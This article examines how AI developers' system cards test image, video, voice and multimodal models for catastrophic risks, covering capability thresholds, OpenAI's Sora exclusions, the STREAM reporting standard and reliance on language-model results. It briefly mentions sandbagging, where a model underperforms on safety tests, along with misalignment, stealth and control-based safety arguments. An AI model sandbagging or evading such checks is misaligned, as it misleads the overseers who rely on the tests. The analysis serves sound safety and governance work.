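# Catastrophic-risk evaluations in system cards for image, audio, video and multimodal AI models

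## System cards, catastrophic risks and the kinds of model at issue

A system card is a public report in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes what the system can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these reports to publish, among other things, their tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The same companies also publish system cards for models that generate images, make video or hold spoken conversations. There is much less agreement about which catastrophic risks developers should test these models for. A model that only produces images cannot break into a power station's computers, but it may well be able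 to draw a correct diagram of a laboratory procedure.

System cards descend from model cards, which are short standard documents about a trained model's uses and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2018, and Google still uses that name for its reports. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prefers the broader term "system card". The term fits, since Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) summarizes one such card as covering safeguards and known limitations as well as the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made tests for catastrophic risk company policy and promised a growing set of evaluations in several tracked categories. OpenAI published a scorecard from that framework with the system card for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. Together, the two were meant to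 give an "end-to-end safety assessment" (*GPT-4o System Card*).

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI names its audience as the public, governments and other firms in the industry. Regulators now have a more specific interest, and in May OpenAI (2026) published another framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The decision to release a model is based on documents other than the system card. OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report and, if needed, a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews these and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The card is the public account of that process, and OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts its full results in separate safety reports and a summary in the model card, according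 to its *Frontier Safety*.

Cards for image and voice models also build on earlier cards. In November 2026, OpenAI's index, *Deployment safety*, listed addenda and updates beside new cards for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 and the voice model GPT-Live-1.1. Safeguards also carry over between models. The safeguards for Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, and the Images 2.0 safeguards go back to Images 1.5.

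### Catastrophic risk and the categories that stand for it

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harm to one person, such as a faked photograph that ruins someone's life, can be serious but falls far below this threshold. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A released pathogen that killed fifty thousand people would be catastrophic but not existential.

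No test measures existential risk directly, because nobody can run the experiment and there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Developers instead identify the main ways a model could bring about a disaster, work out what abilities each would require, and test for those abilities. Each step makes the result a less direct measure of risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on one of the company's leading language models, acknowledges these limits. Multiple-choice biology questions test knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. The company's estimates of harm are very uncertain because data are lacking, and it did not try to quantify the harm from automated AI research. The report describes model evaluations as often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm". Google DeepMind also considered early results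 from a randomised trial in which novices worked in a laboratory with or without a language model's help. This was closer to real conditions, but it still measured success at laboratory tasks, not the likelihood of an attack. A card that places a model below the biology threshold therefore describes the model's abilities, and readers would have to infer the probability of a catastrophe from them.

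Most of these tests look for uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with what they could do without it. The baseline for this comparison varies. For OpenAI's biological threshold, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For Google DeepMind's thresholds, it is a world without generative AI, but the company's expert testers compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what a person could find on the web, and found that the model mostly saved time.

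The two companies' lists of categories overlap a good deal. The table gives OpenAI's list from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), with the first threshold in each area that has one.

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked category. Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm |
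| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category, no threshold | Part of CBRN, same threshold |
| Cyberattack | Tracked category. Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Cyber. Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Tracked category, "AI self-improvement". Equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Machine-learning research and misalignment. Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress |
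| Loss of control | Research categories, no threshold | Same domain as AI research. A lower "tracked" level for stealth and awareness of the model's own situation |
| Manipulation | Not on the list | Harmful manipulation (exploratory). Systematic, substantial change of beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm |

OpenAI adds a risk to its tracked categories only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, evaluations can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company dropped persuasion from the list because it thinks the risk does not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear weapons down to a research category because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Four of the other research categories concern loss of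 control, including sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

Until April 2026, Google DeepMind treated misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as a separate and exploratory area. Version 3.1 merged it with machine-learning research, so the current list has four domains. The manipulation threshold is still exploratory, and the laboratory warns that it may change substantially.

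### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists these thresholds first among the common elements of twelve developers' policies.

OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model with Critical capability opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The safeguard requirement then begins during development, and the framework calls for development to halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards adequate for that level. Requirements also depend on the risk category. A model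 rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs defences against malicious users before release, while the only measure listed for a High rating in AI self-improvement is tighter security, mainly against theft of the model.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each has a somewhat lower alert threshold, meant to show when a later model may soon reach the critical level. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which an internal governance body must approve before general release. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results met the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and the laboratory released the model with precautions in place. Since April 2026 the laboratory has also used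 tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, which require an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

So a threshold seldom forbids release outright, but it changes what the developer has to do first. Developers often act when they only suspect that a model has reached one. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased language model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter isolation from the internet, monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and a stop to work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Work that met them continued. The company also announced that it would revise the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier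 AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review before each stage from research to public release.

All of this depends on finding out what a model can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI's framework prescribes testing with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

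The lists do not specify which models must be tested, a decisive question for image and audio models. OpenAI applies its framework to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already cover, and leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind concentrates on "frontier" models, which it defines by their generality and by reasoning abilities close to or above those of its other models. It may run a lighter check on others, and modality, the form of a model's inputs or outputs, is among the factors it considers. Neither rule settles whether an image generator must be tested, so the decision depends on a judgement about what the particular model can do.

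### Five kinds of model

The simplest case is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture that fits the written request remains. OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 work this way, as did the original version of its video generator Sora. Such a model learns from captioned pictures or clips, so it may reproduce the look of a centrifuge with no usable information on how to run one. Its output is an image or a video, sometimes with a soundtrack. Google DeepMind, for example, advertises its generator Veo as making "cinematic video with audio". The model has no tools and takes no further steps once the file is finished.

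In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into the language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E with the new generator, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. OpenAI expected new risks from the change. The generator can now use what the language model has learned from text, so a labelled diagram of a chemical reaction might be correct rather than only look plausible.

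Some image systems also work on a request before drawing. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has a "thinking" mode that can search the live web, use tools and make several images from one prompt, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). It is therefore no longer limited to information in its training data, and it can put dense, researched text inside an image. An infographic of that kind is effectively a document. The system's ability to act in the world remains narrow, since OpenAI states that its image models cannot write and run code in a way that would allow cyberattacks at scale. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that Images 2.6, released in November, also makes short animations and lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it.

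Voice models have developed differently. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* recounts that the first ChatGPT voice feature chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud, and that its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did everything in one model. GPT-Live, from July 2026, splits the work again. Its voice model listens and talks at the same time, and delegates hard questions to a stronger language model in the background, at launch GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, GPT-Live scored 84.2 per cent on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and 75.2 per cent on a test of web research, against 45.3 and 0.7 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode. These figures do not include the voice model working alone, so they do not show how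 much of the gain comes from delegation, though on web research most of it probably does. By itself the voice model outputs speech, has few tools and cannot run code, but by delegating it can give a caller much of what the language model can find or work out.

The last kind is the general assistant that takes in images and sound as well as text, of which GPT-4o is an early example. Such a model has everything a language model has learned, and it can also interpret a photograph of laboratory equipment or a spoken question. It can write code, answer aloud and, if the product gives it tools, use them to act. Nobody doubts that the full list of catastrophic risks applies to these models, but it is uncertain whether test results in one modality hold for another. Most of the Preparedness evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covered text and vision, although the release's new feature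 was voice.

### The model and the system around it

For all five kinds of model, it matters whether a card describes the model or the system that people use. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system also includes whatever the developer has placed around the model, such as filters, tools, other models, and staff who suspend accounts. A dangerous ability can be present in the model itself or only in the full system, and a safeguard can be part of either.

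Figures in the Images 2.0 card show the difference between what a model generates and what reaches the user. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as violence or sexual content, and used an automated grader to judge the results. In the ordinary mode, 685 of 3,112 images, or 22 per cent, broke the rules. Filters on the prompt and on the image caught 658 of them, leaving 27 that would have reached a user. In thinking mode, the model itself turned many requests into harmless ones, and only 6.7 per cent of its images broke the rules. The filters caught 87.5 per cent of those, compared with 96.1 per cent in the ordinary mode. The proportion of all images that broke the rules and would have reached a user was almost the same in both modes, a little under one per cent. A reader who saw only that last figure would think the model behaved much the same in both. These tests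 covered OpenAI's ordinary content rules, not catastrophic risk, but a card can blur the same distinction when it reports on catastrophic risk.

Delegation makes the line harder to draw. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group found that the voice models could not plausibly be High in any tracked category "when operating without delegation". Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI at least controls which model the voice model delegates to. Since September, outside developers have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products, where it delegates to the models and tools it is paired with, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. With version 1.1, opened to developers in November, they choose the background model themselves, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The information a caller can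 get from such an application then depends largely on a model that OpenAI did not select.

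## Run every category, or leave some out for a stated reason

A developer with a list of catastrophic risks has to decide which ones to test for in a model that only generates images or video. It can test every category on every major release, whatever the model produces, or it can test only for what the model could plausibly do and explain in the system card why the other categories do not apply. OpenAI took the second approach when it released Sora, its first video generator, in December 2024, and its explanation is still the clearest of this kind.

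### The case for a uniform list

Nobody seems to have argued in print for testing an image generator in all the same categories as a language model. OpenAI comes close for the models that its Preparedness Framework covers. Under the April 2025 version, every covered model goes through the whole suite of automated tests before release, and for major deployments the company promises to publish capability evaluations for each tracked category. But the framework covers only models that OpenAI already regards as possibly dangerous. There is still a good argument for going further, though most of its parts come from people who were arguing for something else.

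If a developer runs the same tests on each release, readers can see an ability grow from one video model to the next, well before it comes near a threshold. If the developer waits until the ability looks worth measuring, readers will have no earlier scores to compare with the first one.

A uniform list also protects against bad guesses about what a new model could plausibly do, since the people making those guesses have mostly worked with its predecessors. In *Safety Cases*, a study of how developers might justify releasing advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) accept that red teams (testers who play the attacker) will inevitably miss some routes to harm. They add that new ways of using language models, such as prompting them to reason in steps, have raised their abilities substantially. There has been a related worry in older industries that safety documents often leave out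 important dangers and that reviewers do not notice the gap. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, therefore wanted "risk cases" in place of safety cases, so that reviewers would look for possible failures.

Developers also have an incentive to leave out tests that make their models look bad. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. It doesn't accuse AI developers of anything similar in safety testing, but it notes that some companies have tried several variants of a model to get a better score on ordinary benchmarks. It proposes that developers state before a test which results would change their conclusion.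 A fixed list of categories extends that protection to the choice of tests, because a company that has promised to run every category cannot quietly drop one after an awkward early result.

Running every category on a list can still miss a model's main risk if the list omits it. Four months after the Sora card, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. A company that ran every category on the new list would have tested Sora for help with biology, hacking and AI research, but not for persuasion, the only category in which OpenAI had thought the model might be dangerous.

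Results can also be compared only if developers run the same test in the same way, and often they do not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on three leading language models. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory problems. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and its model o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must find all the correct choices. There o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

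### The Sora argument, step by step

When OpenAI released Sora, its framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reported no evidence of significant risk in the last three. It explained that these risks are "closely tied" to models that can work with computers, draw on scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, abilities that were "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool". OpenAI kept the persuasion category because people could use realistic video for impersonation, misinformation or social engineering.

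As premises and a conclusion, the argument for the three exclusions is roughly this:

1. A model adds significantly to cyber risk only if it can interact with computer systems, to CBRN risk only if it can convey scientific knowledge, and to the risk from autonomy only if it makes decisions on its own.
2. Sora cannot interact with computer systems, cannot convey scientific knowledge and makes no decisions on its own.
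3. Therefore Sora does not add significantly to any of the three risks.

This is a little stronger than what OpenAI wrote. "Closely tied" is looser than "only if", but the conclusion doesn't follow without the stricter wording. OpenAI also concluded only that it had no evidence of a risk, which could be true even if it had never looked for any. The passage cites no test in the three categories, so its conclusion depends entirely on the reasons it gives.

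The first premise holds up fairly well. OpenAI had already placed social engineering under persuasion, which covers cases such as a fake video of a company's director that could help a hacker obtain a password. The second premise becomes outdated more easily, and some parts of it sooner than others. A video model gains access to computers, or freedom to act, only when engineers decide to connect it to tools. (OpenAI also left cyber tests out for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an exclusion it later reversed.) No such decision is needed for scientific knowledge, which a model can pick up from training data or the product can acquire from a language model that the developer has added for another purpose. So the claim about scientific knowledge is likely to fail first. OpenAI partly predicted this in the same card, where it described Sora as a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real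 world.

Within a year there was evidence that the claim no longer held for Sora's successor, Sora 2. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave the model questions from standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They supplied each question as both text and a picture, and asked for a video that showed the written solution while a voice gave the answer. GPT-4o marked the last frame and a transcript of the audio separately. On GPQA, a test of expert-level science, Sora 2 scored 51.5 per cent from the frame and 57.6 per cent from the audio. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, and three leading language models scored between 83 and 87 per cent.

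The research group Epoch AI got a similar result from a much smaller test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*. Epoch AI took ten GPQA questions and asked Sora 2 for a video of a professor holding up a sheet of paper with the letter of the right answer. Sora 2 scored 55 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.

Both groups suspect that the video model may not have worked out the answers itself. Many video products use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generation begins, and that model could add the answer to the prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed whether Sora 2 works like this. If it does, the second premise may still be true of the video model but false of the product, because the user gets the answer whichever component supplied it.

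None of this shows that Sora 2 could help anyone make a weapon. A correct answer letter falls far short of a usable procedure, and Tong and colleagues found that the model struggled to write out fully correct working. Hao AI Lab tested seven video models, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, on 200 undergraduate-level science experiments. Even the best often produced convincing footage with incorrect physics, so someone who learned a laboratory technique from such a video might well learn it badly.

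The premise behind OpenAI's conclusion about CBRN may therefore no longer hold. To keep the conclusion, OpenAI would need a different premise, perhaps that the science in these videos is too limited or unreliable to add to the risk. A developer can only support that claim by testing how much scientific detail a model's videos contain and how often it is correct.

### What an inability argument has to establish

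This kind of reasoning is known in the literature on safety cases as an inability argument. It holds that an AI system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. Clymer and colleagues compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, whereas a control argument, which depends on measures that someone has to keep in place, is like saying that the robber is an adult in jail.

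In the Sora card, OpenAI argued from inability for three categories and from control for persuasion. It cited measures to prevent videos of well-known public figures, as well as metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting to show where a video came from. OpenAI therefore kept persuasion on the list by describing safeguards, and the Preparedness passage contains no measurement of how persuasive Sora's videos were.

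In a complete inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, a red team first works out how people, or the AI system itself, could cause the outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous act, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the plan either. For a biological weapon, the paper's example of a proxy task is scoring above 50 per cent on a set of relevant questions. The developer has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training), ideally on human demonstrations of the same tasks.

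Three further claims are harder to support. The developer must argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the system has it, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be. Since nobody can be sure of any of these, Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. Testers would also set easier versions of each task, so readers can see how far the system is from completing the dangerous version. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, applies the same approach to cyberattacks and breaks each claim into smaller ones until a particular test result supports each of them.

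The Sora argument uses neither proxy tasks nor a safety margin. It infers inability from an understanding of the system instead of from tests, an approach that *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions only in a footnote, as possible in theory. Where such an argument works, it can be better than a test because it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. For example, a program whose only output is a finished video file cannot open a network connection, whatever the prompt.

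But this argument works only for capabilities that the system's design determines, such as whether Sora can send commands to another computer. Nobody can tell from the design what Sora has learned about chemistry. The argument therefore gives good support to excluding cyber and autonomy, but rather little to excluding CBRN.

Even the cyber exclusion is partly a control argument. OpenAI's framework lists a model's lack of output channels, under system architecture, as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model. That safeguard lasts only as long as nobody changes the system, and the change needed might be small. Tong and colleagues had a second model read the writing in Sora 2's videos, and a program that did the same with computer code could also run it. This would be a very roundabout way to write software with today's video models, but an inability argument is supposed to hold for whatever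 an attacker could build around the model.

These arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence for an inability argument, but expect them to stop working for very capable systems, which will be able to do some of the dangerous things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues would have auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval when new evidence undermines it. By that standard, a card should state what would lead the developer to restore an omitted category. OpenAI's use of "currently" in the Sora card implies that the exclusion is temporary, but OpenAI named no result that would end it.

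### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what a developer should report about chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group and number of criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat that each test concerns, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
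| Test construction and grading (9) | The number and format of questions, the origin of the scoring rules, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out full ability |
| Performance (3) | Scores with their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions |
| Baselines (5) | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for their absence and another point of reference |
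| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have overturned it, a short-term forecast, the time available to weigh the results, and any disagreements |

A grader gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for each that it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues think a report supports independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. Developers may withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

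The standard applies only to benchmarks that appear in a report, so it does not cover omitted tests. It assesses only how well the developer describes those benchmarks, so a badly designed test can score full marks if the description is honest and complete. It also excludes red-teaming and trials with human participants. A grader would have almost nothing to assess in a card like Sora's, which contains no chemical or biological benchmark.

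STREAM has a rule for smaller omissions that could easily be extended to missing categories. A developer that gives no human scores for comparison must explain why, with supporting details, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the omission was deliberate or careless. Readers have the same problem when a category is missing. Combined with the criterion on overturning evidence, the rule would require a developer to give its reason for leaving a category out, the facts behind that reason and the finding that would change its mind. In the Sora card, OpenAI gave a reason but supported it only by describing Sora as a video tool.

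Developers have found this last requirement difficult even for tests they ran. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the reports, and no report met any of the other seven. No report specified what evidence would have falsified its conclusion. In the Gemini report, no test met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even in part. A uniform list would not solve this problem and would increase the number of results that readers cannot interpret.

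### Cost, and tests that a model was bound to fail

The obvious objection to a uniform list is its cost, which depends on the kind of test. OpenAI divides its tests into scalable evaluations, which are automated, and deep dives, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. It expects to release models more and more often, so it relies on automated tests for every covered model and reserves deep dives for cases where its safety committee wants more evidence. Requiring a laboratory study for each new image generator would be hard to justify.

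Automated tests take little work to run on language models because the questions already exist in a form the models can answer. For a video model, somebody has to adapt the questions, generate a video for every answer and find a way to mark it. Tong and colleagues used only part of most benchmarks to limit the cost, and marked one set of visual puzzles by hand. Pointless tests also take scarce staff time away from useful ones. McCaslin and colleagues refer to past releases in which safety teams had only days or hours to consider the results.

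OpenAI's external testers for Sora, in nine countries, examined more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024, looking at sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, among other things. A few hundred science questions would have added very little to that work, and Epoch AI learned something useful about Sora 2 from only ten.

The objection about false reassurance is more serious. Suppose a developer gives a video generator a hacking exercise that requires typed commands. The model fails, and the card reports a score below the threshold. No video generator can type, so a dangerous one would fail as surely as a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the failure should not change a reader's estimate of whether the model is dangerous. Yet the entry in the card looks just like the entry for a language model that attempted the exercise and failed. Readers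 would learn more from a sentence explaining that the model cannot issue commands than from the score.

STREAM offers a partial defence, since it asks developers to justify any score they treat as ruling out an ability. Failing a test that no model of this type could pass does not rule out any ability. But a developer may also believe that a model was bound to fail when the test was at fault. On one visual puzzle, Tong and colleagues found that Sora 2's spoken answers were right only 12 per cent of the time. When they took the answer from frames sampled throughout the same video, accuracy was 68 per cent, and when they generated five videos and chose the most common answer, it reached 90 per cent. Testers who had only listened to the audio would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task. In the written mathematics tests, however, the spoken answers were more accurate.

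The tests therefore have to fit the model's form of output, which removes some of the comparability that a uniform list was meant to provide. Scores from a test adapted for video can be used to compare the knowledge in successive video models, but they can't be compared directly with the scores of a language model that answered in text. Every card can still be required to address the same categories, with either a test or a reason for leaving it out.

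On this evidence, the better policy is to allow omissions but test the assumption behind each one when it can be measured. OpenAI could have left the full CBRN suite out of the Sora card and still run a short science test, with a score set in advance that would trigger the full suite. Repeating that test at each release would have produced the record over time that a uniform list is meant to provide, and would probably have revealed the change between Sora and Sora 2. For cyber and autonomy, a description of the model's tools and output channels would mostly be enough, provided that the developer updates it whenever the product changes.

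The developer would still choose which premise to test and which score counts as a warning. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. Those experts could choose which premises to test, though they would need access to the model before release.

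## Rely on the results of the language model behind it

A developer may also leave tests out of a card because it has already run them on a different model. Developers build many image and voice models on a large language model, or have them pass work to one, and they have normally tested that language model in every risk category on their list. OpenAI and Google have both reasoned that a version that generates images or speech therefore needs no new tests for catastrophic risk. This reasoning does not apply to a generator that the developer trained separately, such as DALL·E 3, because no earlier test covers what it learned.

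If the tested language model was below a risk threshold, the new model is also below it, provided that it gives no more help with any harm a person might have in mind. A model can fail this condition without having learned anything new, for example because it can show what the tested model could only describe, or because it has tools that the testers did not enable.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel before it answers. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. An image generator differs from the language model behind it much more than Pro differs from GPT-5.5, so the same rule should lead to separate tests more often.

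### The footnote in the GPT-4o addendum

OpenAI ran no separate catastrophic-risk evaluations on the image generator it built into GPT-4o. According to a footnote in OpenAI's March 2025 addendum, the launch triggered no Preparedness evaluations beyond those originally run on GPT-4o. OpenAI cites its Preparedness Framework there but gives no further reason. The footnote is easy to miss because OpenAI's web page for the addendum contains only the introduction, which describes the document as covering "marginal risks".

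The main text and the footnote can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the main text, OpenAI warns that, without safety controls, the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons", and it names instructional diagrams as a source of new risk. That warning is about what the generator can do that DALL·E could not, while the footnote is about what it adds to GPT-4o, which could already describe a weapon in words. "Weapons" also includes guns, and a schematic for a home-made gun is dangerous, but the harm it could do falls far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

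The footnote is therefore right if a picture adds little to a written answer. The image generator draws on GPT-4o's knowledge, so the knowledge behind both is probably much the same. Training on pictures may have taught the generator a little more, such as how the parts of an apparatus fit together, and written questions might not reveal this. The picture itself may also help, because a correct labelled drawing would save someone from having to work out how to arrange equipment from a written description. In 2026 OpenAI found that generated images could help novices, so the original tests of GPT-4o, most of which covered text and vision, probably could not have settled whether pictures add much.

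The addendum does contain results for a related category, instructions for illicit activities, which includes weapons, violent wrongdoing and theft. Automated red-teaming supplied 309 examples, and with every safeguard switched on, 97.7 per cent of the outcomes stayed within OpenAI's rules. Human testers supplied only 25 examples, compared with 364 for erotic content and 1,266 for violent, abusive or hateful images. An automated grader marked them all. These results measure how often forbidden material got past the safeguards. They don't show whether a weapon diagram that got through would have been accurate enough to use, which a capability test would have to establish.

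The same results give a rare measure of how much protection an image product gets from its language model. In ChatGPT, the chat model receives the request first and can refuse to start the generator. On examples collected from outside testers, filters on the prompt and the finished image alone kept 95.5 per cent of outcomes within the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1 per cent, but the system's score for fulfilling permitted requests fell from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent. OpenAI did not report results for the chat model without the filters. It might have caught many of the same requests, but a developer that relied on its refusals alone would be taking a risk that these figures do not measure.

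### Google's image model cards

Google's image cards rely on the same inference, and the company has become more explicit about it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes an image generator based on the language model Gemini 3 Pro. The card's frontier safety assessment is a single sentence, in which Google reports that it evaluated Gemini 3 Pro and that this model reached no critical capability level. The sentence makes no claim about the image generator, so readers have to infer that the result applies to it too. The card also omits that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold for cyberattack, which Google reports in the language model's own safety report.

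Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gave the missing reason for applying a language model's results to an image generator. The generator is based on Gemini 3 Flash, but Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time. According to the card, Google's assessments showed that the image model was likely to perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google was confident that it was also unlikely to reach a critical level. Relying on the strongest model makes sense, because a weaker model in the same family should be less dangerous. But Google did not say what the assessments were or whether they involved images, and models that perform similarly on general tasks can still differ in what they can draw.

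According to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions again if they have "meaningful new capabilities" or perform materially better. It looks for such changes with capability evaluations. The report's non-exhaustive list of areas for these evaluations includes coding, reasoning and the handling of many languages, but not image generation.

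Gemini 3 Pro Image's new abilities were in drawing, and Google DeepMind lists infographics, chart editing and educational accuracy among them. Human raters compared infographics from different models, and Google converted their choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1268 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1162, which on the usual Elo scale means that raters would prefer the newer model's infographic about 65 per cent of the time. Google evidently thought the improvement worth measuring for customers, but the card gives no sign that anyone considered what it meant for the frontier safety assessment.

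Google DeepMind was more careful when it applied results from one version of Gemini 3 Pro to another. It ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version, then used capability evaluations to check that the final version had not materially changed. As a precaution, it also ran a few extra tests on the final version to look for differences that would require repeating the full set. An image card could report a similar check. The Gemini 3 Pro Image card includes a general statement that Google tests in line with its framework, but neither image card gives a result.

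Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold for these weapons because experts who tried to extract dangerous help found that its biological, chemical and radiological answers lacked usable detail, correct multi-step pathways or step-by-step instructions. A drawing might supply some of what was missing, for instance by showing how to connect pieces of equipment, but for now it would probably not supply much. Google lists small text, long paragraphs and page-length text as weaknesses of both image models, along with limited factual accuracy and occasional confusion between left and right. A person who wanted a long protocol would do better to ask the language model for it.

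These weaknesses support Google's conclusion better than the reasons given in its cards. However, the dense text in OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 suggests that the weaknesses may not last.

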